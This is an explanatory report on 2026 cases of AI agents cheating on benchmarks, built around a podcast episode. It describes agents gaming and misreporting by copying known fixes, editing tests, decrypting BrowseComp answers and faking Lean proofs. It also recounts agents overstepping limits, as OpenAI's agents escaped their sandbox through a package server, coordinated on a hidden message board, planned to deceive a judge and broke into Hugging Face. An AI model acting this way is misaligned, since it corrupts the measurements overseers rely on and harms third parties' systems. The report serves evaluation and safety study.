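# The 2026 cases of AI agents cheating on benchmarks, and what they show

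## The October 2026 episode and how AI agents are tested

On 23 October 2026 the computer security podcast Risky Business Features released *What I learned from cheating clankers*, a 58-minute episode that its technology editor, James Wilson, presented alone. ("Clanker" is slang for a robot.) The episode covered recent cases in which AI agents got scores on tests by means the tests did not allow. An agent is an AI model that works on a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Developers and outside evaluators measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and use the scores to compare models. In the mildest cases of 2026, agents looked up the answers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that in July, agents from the AI company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks,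 apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. People who have studied these cases draw different lessons. Some blame badly built tests, some blame training that rewards cheating, some see a warning about losing control of AI, and some see just ordinary software failure.

According to the episode's short description, the cases changed how Wilson thinks about language models and vulnerability research (the search for exploitable flaws in software), and learning how agents game their tests changed how he works with his own agents. The show notes are more informative, with 26 links, most of them to first-hand material: OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident and an independent assessment of it, the published methods of several benchmarks, launch pages and safety documents from OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, research papers on models that game their rewards, and the code of one test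 task and its scorer. Many of the links concern how much computing effort a developer gave its model, or how many parallel attempts it ran before picking one. These choices also raise scores, but developers make them openly.

### How a benchmark runs

SWE-bench is a convenient example because its workings are public and many later coding benchmarks extend it. *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each one pairs a real bug report or feature request with the project's code as it stood before the fix. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, the makers collected fixes that the projects had already accepted, kept those that answered a reported issue and changed the project's tests, and then ran the tests to confirm that they failed before the fix and passed after it. Some tasks were vague or had misleading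 tests. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) recounts that OpenAI therefore released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had vetted, with three annotators for each.

One attempt at one task goes like this:

1. The task is the issue itself. In one case from SWE-bench Verified, an assertion (a line that stops the program if some condition is false) failed when certain keys and values overlapped. The report suggested removing the duplicates.
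2. The harness, which is the software around the model, gives it the report, the old code, tools for editing files and running commands, and limits on what it may do.
3. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that should keep its actions from affecting anything outside. SWE-bench Verified comes with a harness that builds these environments with Docker, a common tool for the purpose.
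4. The agent reads the code, tries changes and runs them. The harness records every action in a trajectory, also called a transcript.
5. The grader then runs a test suite that the agent was not supposed to see. The attempt counts only if the tests that expose the bug now pass and the older tests still pass, a rule that *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) sets out.
6. The score is the share of tasks that pass.

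In 2023 the best model solved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, reports that later models score above 80% on the Verified subset. The guide also points out that these scores measure the model and its harness together, so the same model can score differently with different tools.

The grader in step 5 checks whether tests pass, but the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can fix bugs. An agent can pass the tests without fixing the bug in several ways. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found examples of most of them when it searched its old transcripts with an AI reviewer and had people check the successful cases. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* describes these examples.

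The simplest way to cheat is to find the answer. The bugs in SWE-bench are real and old, so the repaired code is on the internet. CAISI had left internet access on because agents needed it to install software for the tasks. OpenAI's o3 model used it to download the current version of a project and read the fix. An agent can also find the fix in the project's version history if the makers of the sandbox forget to remove it.

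An agent can cheat almost as well by reading the tests. If it knows which values they expect, it can write code that only returns those values. Sometimes it can pass without knowing the values. On the assertion task above, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the assertion into a comment, so the program skipped it. The duplicates remained, but they no longer caused an error, and the attempt passed. CAISI found five tasks out of 498 that o4-mini passed by removing checks or adding special logic for the test cases.

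An agent can also tamper with grading. Five models in CAISI's records edited test files, for instance to change the expected output or skip a failing test. None gained by it, because the scoring system restores those files before grading. The same edits would have worked under a harness that didn't restore them. The Hugging Face attack is related because an agent that escapes its sandbox may be able to reach answers or a scoring program stored on another machine.

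Security benchmarks often use a different kind of grader. Cybench consists of challenges from past hacking competitions. The agent has to break into a vulnerable system or analyze some files to retrieve a flag, a secret string meant to prove it succeeded. The grader only has to compare strings, which is easy and leaves no doubt about whether the flag is correct. But a correct flag is little evidence of how the agent got it. Competitors publish write-ups of old challenges, and CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had downloaded one, searched it for the characters that begin every flag in that competition, and submitted the match. In another case, agents found a flag that had been accidentally included in a task's configuration file. Every model in the Cybench analysis also tried at least once to guess a flag from hints in the task description, but none succeeded.

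Estimates of how much cheating distorts the scores vary widely. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for CAISI, found successful cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs and a similar share of SWE-bench Verified logs. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 security tasks and audited each trace. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. So roughly 15% of all attempts were cheated passes, about fifty times CAISI's rate. Part of the gap probably comes from the models tested, since CAISI's logs include many older ones and only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded by looking up flags. CAISI also presents its figures as lower bounds. Whatever explains the gap, a low cheating rate in one 2025 audit is weak evidence about how much cheating affects a 2026 score.

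### What counts as cheating

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules to reach a goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. This definition does not require deceit, so an agent that breaks the rules because it misunderstood them has still cheated.

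Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. They sort the cases into solution contamination, where the agent obtains information that reveals the solution, and grader gaming, where it exploits a weakness in the scoring. CAISI's clearest example of grader gaming comes from a benchmark that requires the agent to attack a server through a specific known flaw. The grader checks for an effect such as the server going down. OpenAI's GPT-4o sent the server an endless stream of random data until it stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success even though the agent had never used the flaw.

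The two definitions mostly cover the same conduct, but they can differ when an agent does something nobody thought to forbid, such as searching a version history that happens to contain the fix. That is cheating under CAISI's definition, because the score no longer measures bug fixing. Under AISI's, it depends on the scope of the task, which evaluators do not always specify. CAISI's definition seems better for deciding whether to believe a score. AISI's is more useful for judging an agent by its conduct, because it then matters a good deal whether there was a rule to break.

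Reward hacking, a related idea, means getting a high score in a way that the scorer's designers did not intend. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever behaviour produced the high scores. As Rogero explains, most such scores are stand-ins for something people care about. For example, a developer who wants working code rewards code that passes tests, and the model learns to produce whatever passes the tests.

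Cheating therefore means breaking the limits of a task, while reward hacking means exploiting how the task is scored. An agent that edits a test file to make it pass does both if the edit is still in place at scoring. If the harness restores the file first, the agent has tried to cheat but has not hacked the reward. An agent can also hack a reward without breaking any rules. A hack during a test distorts the score, whereas a hack during training can make the model more likely to do it again. NIST notes that models may have had the chance to learn such strategies in training, before they are evaluated.

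Some unintended solutions are good. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking test in which the company's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader failed the model, though its solution would have left the customer better off. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) place surprising solutions on a spectrum from inventive to degenerate and concede that no objective method separates them. Any count of reward hacking therefore involves some judgement about which solutions to include.

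Two other things inflate scores without any cheating or reward hacking by the agent. One is contamination of the training data. If that data included a benchmark's questions and answers, the model may recall them, and its transcript will show no forbidden action. Looking answers up during the test is a separate problem, and it can affect even a benchmark released after the model.

The other is the developer's choice of conditions. Suppose an agent solves a given task half the time and gets three independent attempts. If the developer counts the task as solved when any attempt succeeds, the chance of success is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three must succeed, it is 0.5³, or 12.5%. Anthropic calls the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts, and recommends choosing between them based on whether one success is enough for the product. Developers can also openly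 raise a score by letting the model compute for longer on each task. Readers who know the conditions can allow for them, which is one reason NIST suggests that evaluators publish the configurations they ran.

In practice, someone has to decide whether each transcript shows cheating. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a paper on training models for cybersecurity work, allows its reviewers to mark an attempt as cheating only on concrete evidence, for example that the model falsified a score or opened a hidden solution. Retries, failed tests and normal use of the network do not count. Reviewers who cannot tell must answer "uncertain", and a verdict of "clean" does not prove that no cheating took place.

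### Before 2026

Reward hacking is much older than today's agents. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, part of an internal benchmark. The company had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire and crashing into other boats, it scored on average 20% more than human players. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 such examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the red block over. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper from 2022, defines a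 stand-in reward as safe if doing better on it can never mean doing worse on the real goal. It shows that, across all possible behaviours, including random ones, this is true only when one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a guide. In January 2025 the evaluation group METR observed language models modifying tests and scoring code, according to NIST. In February Anthropic reported in its safety document for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model occasionally wrote code to return the exact values a test expected, or changed the test. Anthropic traced this behaviour to reward hacking in training. It typically appeared after several attempts at a proper solution had failed, and the model often left a comment in the code marking the special case.

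## Cases in which agents found the answers or the tests, and what that did to the scores

Between March and September 2026, developers and evaluators published five cases in which agents tried to find a benchmark's answers or hidden tests, or to exploit a flaw in its grader. The effect on the results varied widely. In the first case, the score fell by about a quarter of a percentage point. In another, the estimate of the model's ability changed more than twentyfold depending on how the evaluators counted the cheating.

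### BrowseComp, March

BrowseComp tests how well an agent finds obscure information on the web. Its makers published the 1,266 questions with the answers encrypted so that an ordinary search would not find them. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on it in two ways. In one, a single agent did all the searching. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the other, in which an orchestrating agent divided the work among subagents that could search, fetch pages and run code.

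On two questions in the multi-agent runs, the model stopped looking for the answer and searched for the benchmark instead. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes one of these runs, in which the model had processed around 30 million tokens (fragments of words) from dozens of sites in twelve languages, and hundreds of searches had failed. The question was so oddly specific that the model began to treat it as a possible test question. It first checked 122 questions from GAIA, another benchmark for agents, and ruled that benchmark out. It then went through other known benchmarks and sent subagents to search for BrowseComp and its decryption method.

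BrowseComp's public code contained both the encryption method, XOR, and the key. Applying XOR again with the same key restores the original text, so anyone with the key can read the answers. The model's web tool couldn't open the encrypted file, so the model found another copy on Hugging Face, wrote its own decryption program and decoded all 1,266 answers. It then confirmed the decoded answer to one question with a normal web search, but submitted the answer to the other without this check.

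Sixteen more runs tried the same approach and failed, for instance because a site required a login. In four cases the model looked for the benchmark instead of doing the real search and never gave a usable answer, so this kind of cheating can also lower an agent's score.

Anthropic caught the problem with an improved version of its automated pipeline for detecting cheating. The pipeline flagged 11 multi-agent solutions that the model had reached in an unintended way, presumably including the two decoded ones. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those 11 questions, and the model got eight right. This lowered the multi-agent score from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent runs, the pipeline flagged three solutions that the older version had missed. Anthropic marked all three wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

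The Decoder reports rates of 0.87% for such cases with multiple agents and 0.24% with one, which correspond to 11 and 3 of 1,266 questions. The rate may be higher with multiple agents simply because subagents run more searches between them and so have more chances to find a leak.

The model may not have broken any rule. Anthropic had put no limits on how it could search, so the company does not class the behaviour as an alignment failure. The behaviour may not count as cheating under the UK AI Security Institute's definition, which depends on the scope and rules of the task, but it clearly does under CAISI's, because a decoded answer is no evidence of the ability to search. Anthropic's correction of the score fits CAISI's definition.

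### MirrorCode, May

MirrorCode measures whether an agent can rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI, a research group that developed the benchmark with METR, gives the agent the program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. The agent has to work out the program's behaviour by trying inputs and then write its own version. To count as a solution, that version must give exactly the same output as the original on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. The tasks are large. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, an overview of the project, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, which would take an unaided engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. (The best rebuilt versions of that program passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so strictly they failed.)

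METR's Frontier Risk Report came out on 19 May and covered February and March. As Rogero quotes it, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the benchmark, using various elaborate methods to steal the grading material from the testing software. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that, across the tests METR reviewed, agents had cheated in some of the seemingly successful runs on long tasks.

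The 80% is a count of attempts to cheat, and many of them may have failed. It can't be subtracted from a score. It also describes an early version of MirrorCode, and the current one blocks the obvious routes:

- An agent could write a thin wrapper that passes every request to the original program. Epoch AI therefore copies the agent's code to a separate sandbox for scoring, and the original program is absent there.
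- An agent could store the expected output of each test in a table. On average 34% of the tests are hidden, so a table built from the visible ones would pass about 66%, and the pass mark is 100%.
- An agent could tamper with the scorer. Scoring now happens outside the agent's sandbox and only compares the logged outputs with the original's.

Epoch AI then told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded on the current version. This is better evidence that the current version is hard to cheat on than a low cheating rate in ordinary runs, where an agent may not have tried. But it covers only the agents that Epoch AI used, and a stronger agent might find a way to cheat that these missed.

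An agent may also have memorized the programs. Most are open source, so their code was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some they seemed to have memorized. It concludes that memorization did not dominate the results, but can't rule out that it helped.

### SWE-bench Pro, June

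The most damaging figures for a published score come from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and trains its own coding model. SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The tasks still come from public projects whose developers fixed the bugs long ago.

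Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that Cursor used a model to audit 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The auditing model was given the problem and everything the agent had done, but not whether the attempt had passed. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as ones in which the agent had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out.

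In 57% of the trajectories, the agent found the accepted fix or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's version history, which came with the task, for the later change that fixed the bug. A few agents went further. One found a copy of the benchmark online that showed the hidden tests and the official solution. Another got hold of the hidden test files and wrote the exact error message they checked for into its solution.

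An agent can start a task normally and end up looking for an existing solution. This happened on a task from SWE-bench Multilingual, a sister benchmark, about a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing tool. The agent sensibly tried to reproduce the bug using the copy of jq installed in its sandbox. The evaluators had built that sandbox after the bug was fixed, so it did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and started looking for the fix.

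Cursor then closed the two main routes and ran the tests again. The stricter harness replaced the version history with a single snapshot before each attempt and restored the original only for scoring. It also blocked network access, except to a list of approved sites for installing software. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study.

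| Model, on SWE-bench Multilingual | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

These drops change comparisons between models as well as single scores. In the standard harness Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points, and in the strict one by 6. Most of the apparent progress between the two versions therefore came from access to known fixes. Composer 2.5 edges ahead of both GPT models in the standard harness and falls behind both in the strict one. (Whether newer models cheat more in general is a matter for a later section.)

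Cursor has an interest in these findings because it prefers benchmarks built from private code and has one of its own. But it also published the worst result for its own model and says it no longer treats that model's standard score as reliable, so self-serving reporting is an unlikely explanation. The findings are also limited because Cursor used older copies of the tasks, and SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed future changes from the version histories. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt, because agents cheated more when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

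Other researchers have found drops of a similar size. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a paper from three Chinese institutions that identified four leaks that allowed reward hacking in SWE-bench Pro. After the researchers closed them, one of the highest-ranked models scored 21.48 points lower. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

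### GPT-5.6 Sol, June

The day after Cursor's post, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which cheating left METR without a result it could trust. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, a measure that many people use to follow the progress of AI. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, and records how often it completes each one. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, so a model with a two-hour horizon has even odds on a task that takes a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

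METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated on the same basic harness. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions, which revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

The estimate then depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
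|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

At 40 hours a week, 11,400 hours is more than five years of work, so the middle estimate is too imprecise to rule out much. Discarding the attempts had left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. The estimate is based on the task length at which the model's success rate falls to one half. If the model fails the long tasks, that length is near 11 hours, within the range of the tests. If it passes them, its success rate stays above one half on all of METR's tasks, and METR has to extrapolate. Both 71 and 270 hours are longer than the longest task Transformer describes.

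Even the 11.3-hour figure is not reliable. Transformer points out that it would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, and below Claude Mythos. That ranking may be right, or GPT-5.6 Sol may have cheated on some tasks it could have done honestly. METR declined to treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different set-up might have produced a different range of figures.

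The failed measurement mattered because METR was also judging whether the model was capable enough to be dangerous, in particular whether it could fully automate AI research. METR concluded that the model could not, but had to rely on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post, which limited METR's independence. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

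### Google DeepMind's mathematics agents, September

In the cases described so far, each agent that cheated did so within its own attempt. A Google DeepMind paper, however, describes one agent's exploit spreading to others. The technology site tbreak dates the paper to 3 September and names Davide Paglieri as its lead author. The researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate, so they asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, notes that the problems ranged from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures.

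The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library. Whenever the grader accepted a proof, the system added the file to the library for all the agents to study and closed the problem to the others. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt to bypass verification, but only the grader enforced the rule.

According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the run began at 11:18, and the group had honestly solved 37 problems by 12:15. An agent called prover-theta was then struggling with a fault in the grader, which misread any answer with nested parentheses. The agent got around this by giving the expression a name elsewhere in its file and submitting the name.

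While doing so it noticed a much bigger loophole. The grader blocked four Lean commands that could be used for cheating, but not the command for defining local notation, which lets an agent change what the symbols in a theorem mean. For example, if a conjecture says that one quantity is always smaller than another, an agent could redefine the "smaller than" sign to make the statement trivially true, and then prove it. The text of the theorem stays the same, so the grader doesn't detect the change.

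The fake proof went into the library like any other proof. Agents looking for good techniques found it, worked out the trick and copied it. Within 27 minutes, the group had fake solutions to all 34 remaining problems.

According to Clark, only 14% of the agents used the exploit, 9% without hesitation and 5% after first holding back. Some of those that held back saw fake proofs being accepted and concluded that the warning was a bluff. Others kept losing problems they were working on honestly to agents that needed a fraction of the effort. Another 24% refused to cheat and objected by warning other agents, filing bug reports or stopping work in protest. The remaining 62% never noticed the exploit because the problems ran out so quickly.

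The agents that objected sent complaints to a feedback channel they thought reached the organisers, but nobody was reading it during the run. Someone watching only the score would have seen 71 of 71 problems solved. The Next Web reports that the same behaviour appeared in other independent runs, so it was probably not a one-off, but the benchmark's design contributed a good deal. The library distributed the exploit automatically, and honest agents were at a disadvantage because the first accepted proof closed a problem. A benchmark that runs each agent alone would have neither feature.

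### Correcting a score for cheating

When an audit finds cheating, the simplest correction is to count every cheated pass as a failure. Let *p* be the reported pass rate and *c* the share of passes that were cheated. The share of attempts that passed honestly is then

*p*(1 − *c*).

If a model reportedly scored 80% and 63% of its passes came from cheating, as in Cursor's audit, its corrected score would be 0.80 × 0.37, or 29.6%. The same calculation fits Kouremetis's figures for security tasks. Models passed 41.5% of the tasks, 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, and 41.5% × 0.629 gives the 26.1% that they solved without it. At worst, he found scores inflated fivefold, which means that four out of five passes involved cheating.

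The corrected figure is a lower bound on what the agent can do, because it assumes that the agent would have failed every task on which it cheated. That is often wrong. An agent that finds the fix in its first minute has no reason to try the problem, and its transcript tells us nothing about whether it could have solved it. To allow for this, let *s* be the share of the cheated tasks that the agent would have solved honestly. Its true score is then

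*p*(1 − *c*) + *pcs*.

This gives the lower bound when *s* is 0 and the reported score when *s* is 1. A rerun with the leak closed can reveal *s*, which the audit can't. On BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 got 8 of its 11 flagged questions right the second time, so *s* was about 73%. Anthropic did the same for its smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got 5 of 11 right, or about 45%. These are very small samples.

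Cursor's numbers allow a better estimate. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%, but it copied the fix in 63% of its passes, so its lower bound is 87.1% × 0.37, or 32.2%. In the strict harness it scored 73.0%. If the honest passes would pass again and the failures would fail again, *s* is (73.0 − 32.2) ÷ (87.1 − 32.2), or about 74%. So the model could probably have fixed around three quarters of the bugs whose fixes it copied. The 63% is alarming as a measure of the agent's behavior, but it greatly exaggerates how much of the score was false, because closing the leaks removed only 14.1 of the 87.1 points, or about a sixth.

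A third method is to discard the cheated passes and compute the pass rate on the rest, which gives *p*(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *pc*). The table compares the methods on the cases above.

| Case | As reported | Cheated passes count as failures | Cheated passes discarded | Rerun with leaks closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, BrowseComp, multi-agent | 86.8% | 85.9% | 86.7% | 86.6% |
| Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 32.2% | 71.4% | 73.0% |
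| 22 models, security tasks (average) | 41.5% | 26.1% | 30.9% | – |
| DeepMind's agents, 71 conjectures | 100% | 52.1% | 100% | – |

For Opus 4.8, discarding the tasks on which the agent cheated gives a score close to the rerun's, but this may be luck. The method works only if those tasks were about as hard for the agent as the rest. That is plausible if the agent habitually looks for known fixes, but much less so if it cheats when it is stuck, as Opus 4.6 was on BrowseComp after hundreds of failed searches. In that case, discarding removes hard tasks and inflates the score. The DeepMind case is the most extreme example, because discarding the 34 fake proofs leaves only the 37 solved problems and a meaningless score of 100%. Counting the fake proofs as failures gives 52.1%, but that reflects only what the group solved in its first 57 minutes. It might have solved more with time, though the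 remaining problems were probably harder.

The lower bound, *p*(1 − *c*), depends on the audit catching every cheat. If the audit misses some, the honest pass rate is below the bound. Anthropic's original pipeline, for example, missed three unintended solutions in the single-agent runs on BrowseComp. An error in *c* moves the bound more when the score is high. For Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, an error of five percentage points in *c* moves it by more than four points.

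A rerun avoids most of these problems, so it is the better evidence where someone has done one, but its scores can still be too low or too high. Cursor's strict harness blocked documentation and other legitimate help along with the fixes, which may have lowered the agents' scores. No harness can remove a fix that the model remembers from its training, so scores can also stay inflated.

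## Cases in which cheating reached computers outside the test

The cheating described in the previous section affected little besides test scores. In several incidents that came to light between July and September 2026, agents also interfered with computers whose owners had no part in the testing. The largest of these incidents was the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which both companies and a team of outside investigators have described in detail.

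### ExploitGym and the two models

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Its 898 tasks are based on flaws in real software, with 520 in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, 185 in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has to attack a copy of the program on another machine and bring back a flag, which it should be able to read only by running its own code with privileges it isn't supposed to have. With a limit of two hours per task, the best model in the paper, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157.

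Wang and colleagues added a second check, in which another AI agent, the judge, reads the whole trajectory and decides whether the attempt used the flaw in question. An attempt that reached the flag by an easier route fails. OpenAI left this check out of its own version of the benchmark.

Two OpenAI models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, and the other was a research model that the company used only internally and never meant to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, attributes about 95% of the agents involved to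 the research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities, so it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work in its products. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI's system for monitoring chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out while it works) was not running during these tests either. The main remaining barrier was the sandbox, which had no direct internet connection. However, agents could install software from Artifactory, a package server hosted by OpenAI that was directly connected to the internet.

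### Notes between agents, May to July

Agents had been misusing Artifactory for two months by then. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and accidentally left a file there. On 12 May, another agent that was missing a file of protein data left a note on the server asking other agents for a copy. The next day, agents probing the server found notes like this and began to write their own. OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work in isolation, but it had given them a shared login to the server, so any agent could read what another had written.

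By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the server, partly with the help of these notes. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights on the server.

In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents getting onto the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff who investigated traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the agents carried on until the volume of their traffic knocked out the server late on 4 July.

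OpenAI then found signs that agents had taken control of the server. It took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version on 6 July. The rebuild wiped the messages. OpenAI concedes in its public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the people leading this response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. They fixed a security hole, and the cybersecurity tests restarted on 7 July.

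### The new message board and the break-in

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Within about a day, some of them had found new ways to leave messages on the rebuilt server. Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started the board that most of them came to use. It had concluded that its flaw could not yield the flag and had noticed traces of other agents on the server, so it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

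Most of these agents were in a similar position, since 93% of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. They looked for a way to pass anyway, and within hours they had found a method that should have worked. One agent suggested how ExploitGym generates its flags, so that agents could calculate their own without attacking anything. Another confirmed the method by comparing a calculated flag with a real one. But agents had read the ExploitGym paper online, and they expected a judge to read their trajectories and disqualify a calculated flag. Agents called one that had seen its own flag this way "poisoned", because the judge would see that the flag appeared in its record long before any attack that could explain it.

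From 9 July, the agents put most of their effort into deceiving the judge they imagined. A second agent, with the same task but a much larger budget, took over PHASEONE10841's notes and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace the program they were supposed to attack with a weaker copy. Others tried to falsify the records of their own actions, learn how the grader worked, or interfere with it. Several of these experiments required an agent to risk its chance of passing, and agents acting as recruiters pressed agents whose budgets were nearly used up to volunteer.

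On the same day, agents took over a sandbox at Modal, a cloud computing company, where a customer was running CyberGym, a related benchmark. The sandbox gave them a more convenient internet connection. They were also interested in Hugging Face because it hosts records of other agents' attempts at such benchmarks. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

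Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent made a Hugging Face server return internal files, including credentials. After another agent repeated this and posted instructions, hundreds of agents stopped other work to join in. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and the group began to spread through the company's systems. Over the weekend, agents ran code on dozens of servers. They collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging, and copied four private code repositories and some private benchmark data.

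Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. METR does not know why. Activity on the board fell sharply, but the remaining agents kept copying data until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

### Detection and disclosure

For a week, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous system of AI agents but could not identify the model behind it. The company had found no sign that the intruder had altered the public models and datasets on its site. Its staff had first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a record of the attack with more than 17,000 events. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff used an open-weight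 model on their own machines instead. The attacking agents were not blocked in this way because OpenAI had turned off their safeguards.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI's agents were still running and were again targeting the company's own network. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. A security alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting down its ExploitGym runs, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the moment of discovery, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

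OpenAI later estimated that its chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be right, but it is for the monitors OpenAI had in August, after it had studied the incident and knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff who received one on 27 June let the agents continue even though they had correctly worked out what the agents were doing.

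### An attack for no gain in score

OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so an agent that had calculated its flag on 9 July could have submitted it and passed. According to OpenAI's summary, nothing the agents went on to do improved their scores.

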